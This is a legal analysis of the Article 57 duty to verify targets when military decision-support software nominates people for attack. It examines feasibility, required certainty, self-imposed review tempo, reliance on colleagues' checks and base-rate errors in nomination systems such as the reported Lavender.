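# Human verification of machine-nominated targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I

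## The duty to verify targets and how machine nominations enter it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty negotiated between 1974 and 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under the duty to verify, the people responsible for an attack must first do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, meaning a person or object they may lawfully attack. Armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. A machine nomination is a person or object that such a system proposes as a target, and the reviewer is whoever accepts or rejects the proposal, whatever their rank or title.

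Suppose a reviewer sees a name on a screen, with a score beside it and more names queued behind it. The reviewer accepts it within seconds (about twenty, in one disputed press account of Israeli practice in Gaza), and an aircraft strikes the named person that night. The review time alone does not settle whether the attacker has done what Article 57 requires, because much depends on what other people had established before the name reached the screen and on what a longer review could have found.

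### Who must verify, and what

The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States have disagreed about how far down the ranks that phrase reaches. Switzerland joined the treaty with a reservation confining the obligations of Article 57(2) to commanders at battalion level and above. Neuman (2021), a former head of the Israeli military's international law department speaking in a personal capacity, finds no reason in *Considering the Principle of Precautions* to read such a limit into the text. In his view, the duty depends on authority and practical capability, so even a soldier carrying out an attack may have to verify the target where that is feasible. Australia's 1991 declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, also mentions people who execute attacks, along with those who plan and decide on them.

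If Neuman is right, a junior analyst whose acceptance of a nomination moves a name onto a strike list can personally owe the duty to verify. Under the Swiss reservation, only the commander would owe it, and the analyst's work would count as part of the commander's verification.

People remain responsible on either reading. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that planners nearly always work from second-hand information, and that each link in the chain has its own level of liability. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information. Those who decide need no personal knowledge of the target, but they answer for wrong decisions reached through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. He was not writing about machine nominations, but his reasoning seems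 to extend to them fairly directly, since software cannot bear liability and its reliability is therefore the responsibility of the people who chose it, configured it and act on its output.

Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" its targets. "Feasible" means, roughly, practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Verification starts well before the final approval. Quéguiner describes it as gathering, assessing and quickly circulating information about potential targets, systematically using the most effective means reasonably available. He does not think a party must own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal similarly said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting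 and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the technical means at hand to identify targets properly.

Verification covers whether the target is a civilian or a civilian object, whether it has special protection, as a hospital does, and whether any other provision of the treaty prohibits the attack. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, read that last part as including proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. So even if a machine correctly nominates a fighter, the attacker must still determine whether it may bomb the apartment block where he sleeps.

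Under the treaty, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those last words matter for anything that draws on stored data, because a database entry that was true when it was made may be false by the time somebody relies on it. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer by specialists in the law of armed conflict on the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, gives the example of a girls' elementary school in Minab. The site had been a Revolutionary Guard facility many years earlier, but the specialists write that it was undeniably civilian when a Tomahawk missile hit it on the first day of the war.

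### A duty of conduct

Quéguiner states explicitly that the provision imposes no obligation of result, meaning a duty to bring about a particular outcome. The duty to verify is a duty to behave in a certain way. A staff that makes every feasible check but still strikes a civilian because convincing evidence was wrong has not breached this duty merely by being mistaken.

The same logic applies when an unverified target turns out to be lawful. Quéguiner holds that launching a bombing raid on mere suspicion itself violates the principle of distinction (the rule that parties must direct attacks only at military objectives), even if the man killed turns out to have been a commander. Sassòli and Quintin treat verification as a kind of procedural obligation that flows from distinction, because attackers who skip feasible checks deliberately put themselves in a position where they cannot tell military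 objectives from civilian ones.

Several states made declarations to keep their officers from being judged by hindsight. Austria declared that the information "actually available at the time of the decision is determinative", and Algeria and Australia made similar declarations. The more sensible reading is that these declarations protect an officer who looked and was deceived, but give much less protection to one who could have opened the file and didn't. The duty to verify is a duty to get information, and counting only what a reviewer had already seen would reward reviewers who opened no files.

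Sassòli and Quintin write that unsuccessful precautions do not make past attacks unlawful but may oblige the attacker to revise its practice. They cite the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which faulted Eritrea for failing to take appropriate action to prevent a recurrence after an attack missed its planned targets. This matters for a force that uses machine nominations because the same software, with the same settings, may repeat the same kind of error many times. Once the force has learned of the error, it can no longer claim that a recurrence was unexpected.

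Article 57 does not set a minimum time for verification, a number of independent sources, or a rank for the approving officer. Quéguiner accepts that some targets appear so suddenly that the attacker can only run an accelerated analysis on criteria set in advance, but he insists that even this must leave room for practical precautions. A twenty-second review therefore does not by itself prove a breach. Officials often offer only the reassurance that a human approved the target, which does not prove compliance either.

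### States that never joined the treaty

Additional Protocol I binds only its parties, which do not include three of the states most often at issue here: the United States, Iran and Israel. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United States and Iran signed the Protocol on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, and it lists Israel as neither a signatory nor a party. Article 57 therefore does not apply as treaty law in the 2026 war between those three states. It does apply between Russia and Ukraine, which ratified the Protocol in 1989 and 1990 respectively.

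Customary international law binds states that are not party to the Protocol. Its rules arise from the general practice of states when states accept that practice as law. Specialists at Just Security conclude that the treaty's core provisions on targeting generally reflect custom and so bind every state, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026) on the Iran war states the same view. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify was already law when diplomats wrote it into the Protocol, but the ICRC's commentary calls the requirement new. American practice gives the rule some support. Sassòli and Quintin note that a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet reproduces the wording of Article 57(2)(a)(i) exactly.

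The existence of a customary duty to verify is thus fairly well established, but its limits are less certain. Neuman says that custom requires certain precautions but that states disagree about their exact scope and wording. The United States objects to "feasible" and prefers "practicable", combined with a reasonableness standard for judging commanders. Sassòli and Quintin answer that "feasible" has the widest support among states, but concede that actual practice can hardly show which word custom contains.

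Parties and non-parties to the treaty differ more sharply in how they must treat doubt. A party that is unsure whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use must presume that it is not, and Sassòli and Quintin conclude that this presumption has not become customary law. They add that this frees a non-party less than it might seem, because an attacker in genuine doubt must still do everything feasible to find out how the building is being used.

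Customary law also extends the duty to conflicts that the treaty does not cover. Additional Protocol I governs international armed conflicts. The treaty rules for conflicts with or between armed groups, Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II, contain nothing on precautions in attack. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law found the same rules on precautions in both kinds of conflict. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare reached the same conclusion using a stricter test for custom, which gives its agreement more weight. The ICRC also describes the law on the conduct of hostilities as resting on Additional Protocol I and on parallel custom for both kinds of conflict. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) is slightly more cautious and calls the rule "likely" customary in both.

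### Where a nomination enters the path to a strike

Wolf's examples of decision-support systems include those that propose targets, calculate the civilian damage to expect from an attack, and suggest a course of action. A person takes the final decision in every case, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This distinction is mostly formal if the reviewer has no practical way to reject what the system proposes.

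The best-known description of a nominating system comes from +972 Magazine, which reported in April 2024 that Israeli software called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a militant. According to the report, a second program then alerted operators when that person reached home. The facts are disputed, and Wolf uses the account as an illustration without claiming it is accurate. He divides the path from intelligence to strike into stages, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

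| Stage | Question at this stage | How a civilian becomes a target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects may the force attack? | The class includes people whom the law protects |
| Choice of method | Will soldiers, analysts or software sort individuals into that class? | The method has limits that produce wrong matches |
| Choice of features | Which signs mark a member of the class? | Civilians show the same signs |
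| Classification | Does this individual belong to the class? | The software or the analyst gets it wrong |
| Identification and location | Is the person at this place the one on the list? | Somebody else is carrying the phone |

A nomination of the kind +972 described emerges at the classification stage, where the reviewer confirms or rejects it. By then other people have chosen the class, the method and the features, perhaps months earlier and for thousands of cases. A reviewer with one case and little time can catch a case that does not fit the class, but has almost no chance of noticing that the features pick out, for example, everyone who shares a phone with a cousin in the targeted organisation.

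Wolf argues that the legal duty must reach those earlier choices, because otherwise a force could undo its own careful verification. He imagines planners who thoroughly establish that a factory is a military objective, then order the attack from so high up that the crew cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it mistook for a different building, also supports his view. If the purpose of the rule is to keep civilians from being hit by mistake, there is no good reason to exempt any stage at which the mistake can start. This argument rests on the rule's purpose, and most of the older literature discusses only whether an object qualifies as a military objective, but it is hard to see a counter-argument.

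Wolf also finds a gap in existing procedures. NATO and US targeting doctrine covers most of his stages under other names: target development and validation, rules of engagement, and the "find" and "fix" steps of an attack. But those procedures typically assume that soldiers settle a target's status when they physically encounter it, and so need to answer only one question, either "is this a member of the group?" or "is this person X?". When a system nominates people from data and their whereabouts are unknown, both questions arise, and the second remains open even after a reviewer has properly answered the first.

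The people who verify a target also depend on each other's work. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, treats the decision that something is a military objective as one of the points where the quality of intelligence analysis matters for civilians. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional and critical walk-through made with the AI Now Institute, shows how superficial that analysis could become. Software scores a man seven out of ten, the threshold for membership of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes, looks at only some of the evidence and confirms. The system then generates an intelligence report, and the unit's command quickly signs off on it. The story illustrates how a commander could believe that two people had checked a target when neither had checked it thoroughly, though it is not evidence of how any army behaves.

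How much checking is possible depends heavily on the tempo of the operation. In deliberate targeting, staff develop and approve targets before the operation. A nomination goes onto a list, and days or months may pass before anyone acts on it. The delay leaves time for checks, but it also gives the information time to become outdated.

Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that a force finds, or that change, too late for the planned cycle. The nomination arrives during the operation, and the reviewer may be the last person able to stop a mistake. The legal duty is the same as for planned targets. Neuman, who draws a similar line between pre-planned and "immediate" targets, stresses that besides having less time, the person deciding on an immediate target is usually more junior, with fewer lawyers and intelligence officers to ask and less information.

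## What "everything feasible" demands and how certain an attacker must be

The word "feasible" in Article 57 allows for these differences in time and information. This allowance is harder to accept when the attacker causes the hurry than when the enemy does, because an attacker that chooses how many targets to strike and how fast also chooses how little time its reviewers get.

### How the drafters arrived at "feasible"

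Early drafts of the rule were stricter than the final text. In 1956 the ICRC proposed that attackers take "all possible precautions" against civilian losses, and a 1972 draft said they "shall ensure" the result. Several government experts objected that absolute duties would be unworkable in combat and suggested "reasonable precautions". The ICRC then offered the diplomatic conference a choice between an absolute duty to verify and one limited by reasonableness. The delegates chose to limit the duty, but they used the word "feasible" because some of them found "reasonable" too subjective. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces this history.

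States then explained what they understood "feasible" to mean. When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, its delegation said that feasibility depended on all the circumstances of the attack, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner writes that this seemed to allow belligerents to put their military interests first. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, the United Kingdom instead defined a feasible precaution as one that is "practicable or practically possible", in light of "all circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations". Canada, France, Germany and several other states made similar declarations, and a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons contains the same definition.

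The amended wording makes civilians a consideration without specifying how much weight they carry. Military manuals add lists of factors. The American list covers the effect on the mission, the risk to the attacker's forces, the likely humanitarian benefit, the time, money or other resources required, and whether the precaution would rule out other courses of action. A Dutch manual of 1993 lists freedom to choose means and methods, available intelligence, and available time.

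It is doubtful whether money should count in judging what is feasible. Sassòli and Quintin, writing about precision weapons, hold that an attacker choosing between weapons should ignore financial cost but may save scarce weapons for the targets that most need them. If the same reasoning applies to staff, a force may reserve its few good linguists for doubtful target files, but it may not skip a second check because overtime is expensive.

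### Benefit against cost

On Wolf's reading of the definition, a measure is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs what the attacker loses by taking it. The benefit is the number of civilians the measure saves from death or injury. The losses can include time, staff, and genuine targets that get away.

Wolf's example is a change to the software that would halve its errors but delay its use. If two in every ten nominations are false, the change would remove 100 of the 200 errors in 1,000 nominations. If only one in a hundred is false, it would remove five of ten. The attacker might have to accept the delay in the first case but not in the second. An attacker that has never measured its error rate cannot make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution available. He also holds that even if a precaution is infeasible, the attack must still satisfy the rules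 on distinction and proportionality.

Schmitt and Schauss make a similar comparison but set a different threshold. They consider a precaution infeasible only when its expected military disadvantage is "excessive" relative to the expected civilian harm, by which they mean a significant imbalance. They say they chose the word to stress the weight of military considerations, but as written, their test requires more of an attacker than Wolf's. They would still require a check whose military disadvantage slightly outweighs its benefit, while Wolf would excuse the attacker from it.

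According to Quéguiner, a commander may attack only once convinced, on all the information available to him, that the target is military. If in doubt, he must get more information first. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol is stricter, saying that planners must call for additional information "even if there is only slight doubt" and order further reconnaissance if necessary. Ian Henderson and William Boothby, who have both written books on the law of targeting, think this standard is too high.

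A reviewer might believe that a nomination is probably right but notice that the man's phone may have changed hands last month. An hour's work would settle the question. Wolf's reading requires the reviewer to consider what would be lost by spending that hour, while the stricter readings require him to investigate because he has a doubt. The stricter readings cannot make such losses irrelevant, since states expressly agreed to count military considerations. But Wolf's view, taken alone, could let an attacker act on an unresolved doubt whenever resolving it was slightly inconvenient.

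The two sides are closer than they appear. Schmitt and Schauss, who generally defend the commander's discretion, say that an attacker who is already certain enough to attack must still exhaust the feasible means of verification while any doubt beyond mere speculation remains. This suggests a sensible way to combine the readings, in which doubt obliges the attacker to look further and the extent of the search depends on the burden it would impose. The reviewer with the phone problem would then need a reason not to spend the hour checking.

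### When the attacker sets the pace

Suppose a force's software produces several hundred nominations a day and its commanders want a decision on all of them by evening, so each reviewer has about a minute per name. Nobody opens the file on a man who turns out to be a baker, and the force later explains that there was no time. Can a shortage of time that the attacker created make a longer review infeasible?

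The attacker has a respectable case that circumstances of its own making affect what is feasible. States agreed to count "all circumstances ruling at the time" and did not exclude those an attacker creates. Speed is also a military consideration in the ordinary sense, because a quick strike can hit an enemy before he disperses or fires. Schmitt and Schauss want military considerations read broadly, to include opportunity costs and the chance that the enemy will reposition. Wolf accepts that when reviewers take longer, the same staff process fewer targets, and he counts this as a military disadvantage.

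It is also hard to decide which self-imposed constraints to disregard when judging what is feasible. Almost every shortage of time in an attack is partly the attacker's choice, since the attacker could usually wait or not attack at all. If chosen constraints never counted, "feasible" would again mean "possible", the standard that the experts of 1972 found unworkable. A force could also argue that it need not hire enough analysts to spend an hour on every nomination, just as it need not buy sophisticated reconnaissance equipment.

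However, the duty to verify binds those who plan an attack, and planners set the pace of review. An officer who demands 300 decisions by evening has also made a decision about verification, even if he did not think of it that way. Judging only what the reviewer did in the minute available would leave the officer's decision unexamined.

Article 57(1) supports the same point. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all "military operations", and Quéguiner as well as Schmitt and Schauss read this as a separate duty that applies beyond individual attacks. On that reading, commanders must consider civilians when they set the tempo of operations. The United States reads the paragraph more narrowly, so the argument is less persuasive to American lawyers.

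The closest precedent is the dispute over how high NATO aircraft flew over Yugoslavia in 1999. NATO flew high to protect its crews, and human rights organisations complained that this made targets harder to identify. In one incident, aircrews bombed Kosovo Albanian refugees after mistaking them for a military convoy. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that flying lower would have made this less likely.

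A. P. V. Rogers, a British writer on the law of targeting, accepted that commanders may set a minimum altitude. He argued that an aircrew that cannot safely get close enough to identify its target should not attack if the lack of verification puts civilians in real danger and no friendly forces are in immediate danger. Sassòli and Quintin endorse his approach. Applied to tempo, it lets commanders set the pace of operations but requires them to carry out fewer attacks rather than check targets less thoroughly when time is short.

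Another problem with the attacker's argument is that, if a growing queue is enough to make careful review infeasible, the law requires less checking of each name as the software nominates more. A reviewer with ten names a day can spend half an hour on each, but with 500 in the queue, half an hour on one leaves dozens of others waiting. By contrast, Sassòli and Quintin argue that a force with drones can gather better information in real time, and that others can therefore expect more precise information from it. Similarly, a force whose software saves thousands of hours of analysis could spend some of those hours on review.

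Wolf's own comparison can resolve this if the attacker counts what it would actually lose by slowing down, since processing more names is not in itself a military advantage. If a rocket crew is about to fire, one extra minute of checking may lead to deaths, and the attacker may count that risk regardless of who set the general pace. It loses little by spending another day checking a junior fighter who sleeps at the same address every night, because it can still strike the next day.

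The difficult case is a queue of mostly genuine, fleeting targets, some of which will escape if review is slower. The attacker must still weigh that loss against the risk to civilians in the same queue, and may be able to reduce the loss by adding reviewers or putting the urgent names first. A force that considered neither option has a weak case for saying that a longer review was infeasible. This is the better view, but it rests on the purpose of the rule and on analogy, so a state that values speed could reject it without contradicting the treaty's express words.

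### What past errors change

A check that was arguably optional in the first week of a war may be obligatory by the third month. The legal test stays the same, but by then the attacker knows more about how often its methods fail and therefore how many civilians a further check would spare.

Sassòli and Quintin give two examples, both from Human Rights Watch. After a cluster bomb malfunctioned in an attack on an airfield in the Serbian city of Nis in May 1999, the White House quietly restricted the use of such bombs. In Iraq in 2003, the United States kept targeting Iraqi leaders using coordinates from satellite phones, even though the strikes repeatedly missed the leaders and killed civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing in this way could amount to a failure to take all feasible precautions. The targeting method used in Iraq closely resembles that of a system that nominates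 people from phone data.

The prosecutor's committee was more forgiving of isolated failures. It said that if precautions have worked "in a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures does not necessarily mean the precautions are inadequate. Quéguiner adds that each incident still needs its own review.

Percentages can also mislead when the numbers are large. If 98 per cent of 10,000 approved nominations are sound, 200 are not. A commander who looks only at the percentage may conclude that the process works and never examine the 200, most of which may share a cause he could quickly remove.

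Experience can also weaken the case for a particular check. If a force learns that its second reviewer almost never catches anything the first one missed, the second review has little humanitarian benefit. The force may then drop it, but Wolf's comparison would favor spending the time on something that works better.

### How certain is certain enough

The Protocol says little about when an attacker may stop verifying a target. Under Article 50(1), an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one. Article 52(3) contains a matching presumption for objects normally in civilian use. Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of these provisions, which would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt.

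The delegates who drafted the Protocol did not define how much doubt is enough for a person to be presumed a civilian. They rejected two amendments on when the presumption should end. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act, and Australia proposed that it last until somebody established the person's status in another way.

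Sources widely agree that an attacker needs more than speculation. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference and later wrote a commentary on the Protocol, say that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on "mere speculation". The US manual likewise excludes attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds. Beyond this minimum, sources define the required certainty differently, as the examples collected by Schmitt and Schauss show.

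| Formula | Where it comes from | When the attacker must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial doubt" | British military manual | Substantial doubt remains after an assessment of all available information |
| "Reasonable certainty" | US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq, under the name "positive identification" | The attacker is not reasonably certain that the target is legitimate |
| A reasonable attacker's doubt | Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | The doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same position abstain |
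| "Near certainty" | US policy of 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | The attacker is not nearly certain of the target, or of sparing non-combatants |

The last entry is a policy that the United States imposed on itself, so it does not show that states accept a fixed legal threshold. Schmitt and Schauss argue that "positive identification" does not show this either. Britain weakens its formula by adding that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation.

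The US Department of Defense has changed its position on how commanders should treat doubt about a target's status. In the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, it denied that the Protocol's two presumptions were customary law, a position that Schmitt and Schauss consider mistaken, and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information available. In its July 2023 revision, it told them to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision still does not specify how strong that indication must be.

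### A threshold that moves with the target

Schmitt and Schauss argue that no single level of certainty could suit every attack. The more valuable the target, they say, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express the idea as an inequality:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the value placed on the harm if the target turns out to be a protected person or object, and PUH is the probability of that harm. The attacker may treat the target as a military objective when the left side is larger.

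PDE is the probability that the identification is right, multiplied by the probability that the strike kills the target and by the strength of the link between that death and the wider effect. That link is weak if, for example, a capable deputy replaces a dead commander the same day. PUH is the probability that the target is really a protected person, multiplied by the probability that the strike kills them. Harm to bystanders is assessed separately, under proportionality.

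The two authors offer this as a way of thinking and warn against using it for arithmetic. A little arithmetic is still the quickest way to see what it implies. When the target is a person, the chance that the strike kills is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. Assume also that the death would fully achieve the desired effect, and call the probability of a correct identification p. The attack then passes the test when

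p > VUH / (VUH + VDE)

If the effect and the possible harm have equal value, p must exceed 50 per cent. If the target is a junior fighter whose death is worth a quarter of that harm, p must exceed 80 per cent. If he is a senior commander whose death is worth four times that harm, p need only exceed 20 per cent.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1). On these assumptions, the attacker could lawfully target a person with a 25 per cent chance of being the commander, even though that person is most likely a civilian. The authors accept that a valuable enough target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification. But if the presumption is to have any effect, it should at least rule out attacks on people who are probably civilians.

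Other scholars also let the required certainty vary but set it higher. Geoffrey Corn borrows the graded standards of American search-and-seizure law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional battle, but something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets away from active hostilities. Adil Haque requires at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, based on evidence that clearly outweighs any to the contrary. Above that minimum, he would raise the required certainty steeply as the target's value falls, because he thinks killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, but his minimum fits the treaty's presumption better than their inequality does.

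The moving threshold is demanding for users of high-volume systems. Armed groups have far more junior members than commanders, so a long list of nominated fighters will consist mostly of people whose deaths have modest military value, and these are the people for whom the inequality requires the most certainty. A force that applies one cut-off score to commanders and couriers alike is using the kind of fixed threshold that Schmitt and Schauss reject. Wolf points out that lowering the cut-off adds both more real fighters and more civilians to the list. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore chooses a standard of certainty for every name on the list, usually without having seen any of them.

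### Relying on other people's checks

Since those who order air strikes nearly always work from other people's information, the law has to distinguish reasonable reliance from mere assumption.

The prosecutor's committee addressed this by looking at the system as a whole. It required commanders to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, but left them and their aircrews "some range of discretion" over which resources to use and how. It seems to follow that a commander who has built a sound system may normally trust what it produces, and that an analyst's signature does little to help a commander who has not built one.

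Israel has made a related argument about its own software. Wolf reports that it responded to press accounts by asking critics to consider the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without the software. The argument is legally sound if the facts support it. If an analyst has already established from separate sources that a man commands a rocket unit, a later reviewer may need only a few seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. But if the analyst just read the software's output and agreed with it, those few seconds are the only verification. A general description of the process cannot show which happened in a particular case.

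Israel's Supreme Court set a demanding standard in December 2006, when it ruled as the High Court of Justice on a challenge to the policy of targeted killings. It declined to declare such killings always lawful or always unlawful. It treated members of militant organisations as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Before attacking such a person, it held, the army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about his identity and activities. The army bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify carefully in case of doubt. The court also required an independent investigation after the attack into whether the identification was accurate.

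The judgment applies to Israeli forces even though Israel never joined the Protocol, and it places the burden on the army as an institution. Officers can divide the work of verification, but someone must be able to show afterwards that their combined work met the standard. That will be difficult if the army cannot reconstruct who checked what, however many people approved the target.

Someone carrying out an attack may no longer rely on the planners' judgment once he sees that something is wrong. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Quéguiner reads this as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces involved. In his example, a tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge notices that fleeing civilians have taken shelter beneath it. The driver may not assume that the planners took them into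 account. He must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave or his superiors have confirmed the order in light of what he has seen.

Bothe, Partsch and Solf are more sympathetic to the driver who obeys. They point out that one crew in a coordinated operation cannot weigh the whole operation's military advantage against the harm in front of it. That is a fair point about proportionality, but it has much less force when the question is whether the target has been correctly identified.

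NATO planners acted on such a doubt on 14 April 1999. After a series of attacks on vehicles in Kosovo, they began to wonder why Yugoslav forces would travel in such a large convoy. They sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look and suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes. When the crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, the planners called off all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that it does not excuse the planners if they should have had doubts before the first bombs fell.

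Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update its information in case the target has changed. A reviewer who relies on a colleague's work therefore needs to know what the colleague checked and when, and must have seen nothing that contradicts it. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score doesn't know what was checked or when, and is in practice relying on the software.

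## Finding out what a machine nomination has already established

Before relying on a nomination, a reviewer needs to know which questions other people or the software have settled, and how reliably. The reviewer can ask about them in the order of Wolf's stages, from legal qualification to identification and location.

### Choices made before the name appears

Humans still make the legal classification, and Wolf finds few signs that states intend to let software decide which groups are lawful targets. But the lawyers' definition can change when developers build it into software. In a published account of its targeting rules, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) defines targetable people as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. Software that learns from examples, however, selects for whatever those examples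 have in common. If developers include examples of people with any affiliation to a banned organisation, the software will select for affiliation.

Human Rights Watch (2024) raises this possibility because Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, though the organisation does not know which examples the developers used. A lawyer could detect the problem by comparing the written definition with a sample of the training examples. A reviewer could detect it only in an obvious case, such as when the nominee is a ministry payroll clerk.

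The choice of method can also raise the number of errors. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to make more false nominations than analysts working by hand, so a force has to compare the two, ideally on cases where it already knows the answer. The comparison should include the staff and time needed for review. RUSI, a London defence institute, expects that commanders would want several people to cross-check a target, which would occupy analysts and offset part of the time the software saves.

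False nominations are especially hard to count when software uses positive unlabeled learning, a method that starts from people already marked as members of a group and searches a large, unconfirmed population for others who resemble them. That population contains both civilians and undiscovered members, so developers need a separate set of confirmed civilians to find out how many the software wrongly flags. In February 2023 an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that, according to Human Rights Watch, used this method. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts who is one.

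### Features that only correlate with being targetable

Wolf distinguishes between legally determinative features and proxy features. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone targetable. Suppose lawyers have concluded that a force may attack people who are transporting munitions for an armed group. A system that detects people doing this is using the same feature as the lawyers. A proxy feature only tends to accompany the legally determinative one. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targetable as members of the enemy's armed forces, whatever they wear. It is a very reliable proxy in a conventional war, where nearly every soldier wears one and almost nobody else does.

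No proxy identifies fighters who hide among civilians as well as a uniform would, so a system must combine weaker ones. Human Rights Watch cites possible examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. In a hypothetical example by Wolf, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90 per cent probability of being a member. With nine, the probability falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing.

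Combining proxies helps less when they have a common cause. A family that loses its home in an air raid may move, replace its phones and join a chat group for displaced neighbours, all in the same week. If one of the neighbours is a militant, the family shows three suspicious features because it lost its home, not because it took part in the fighting. Software trained on peacetime data could wrongly flag people in this position thousands of times.

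Wolf describes a similar problem with ethnicity. If most fighters in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of membership. It may then wrongly flag more civilians in a place where they share the fighters' ethnicity.

The people best able to notice a bad feature are those who can test it on confirmed civilians from the area where the force will use it. The yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, IEMed (2025), recommends assessing strikes afterwards and feeding the lessons back into the models, and criticises the Israeli military for apparently not trying to do this. Such assessments are necessary, but they find an error only after someone has died because of it.

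### Why a low error rate can still produce many false nominations

At the classification stage, the system applies its features to individuals. Wolf separates malfunctions, in which software flags someone who does not show the features, from errors that come from the features themselves. A reviewer with access to the data can catch a malfunction, perhaps by noticing that the suspicious calls came from another number. If the nominee did make the calls but is a civilian, every entry in the file is correct, so checking the entries will not reveal the error.

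The number of such errors depends heavily on how rare members of the armed group are in the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 belong to the group and the rest are civilians. The system flags 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of civilians.

| Invented example | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
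| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All adults | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 27,800 nominations (about 65 per cent) are correct, even though the system wrongly nominates just one civilian in a hundred. Civilians outnumber members 49 to one, so one per cent of them is 9,800 people.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the system runs, the odds that a randomly chosen adult is a member are 1 to 49. The system is 90 times as likely to flag a given member as it is to flag a given civilian, so a nomination raises the odds to 90 to 49, a probability of about 65 per cent.

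If the group had only 2,000 members, the same system would nominate 1,800 of them and 9,980 civilians. Only 15 per cent of its nominations would then be right, even though the software had not changed. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. When targets are rare, a flag becomes unreliable once the expected number of false flags approaches the number of true ones. A force can fall into this trap if it tests a system in a militant stronghold and then uses it across a whole territory.

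An "accuracy" figure alone is therefore of little use to a reviewer. The system in the table classifies 98.8 per cent of adults correctly, clears 99 per cent of civilians and finds 90 per cent of members, and a developer could honestly call any of these its accuracy. A system that never nominated anyone would classify 98 per cent of adults correctly. The reviewer needs the share of nominations that are right, which is 65 per cent. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the underlying accounts, reports that Lavender was "only 90% accurate", but a reviewer would need to know what that figure is a percentage of to interpret it.

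The 65 per cent is an average, and people just above the cut-off are probably less likely to be members than people at the top of the list. The reviewer should therefore ask how often nominations with a similar score have proved right. A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90 per cent chance of membership only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten people with that score are members.

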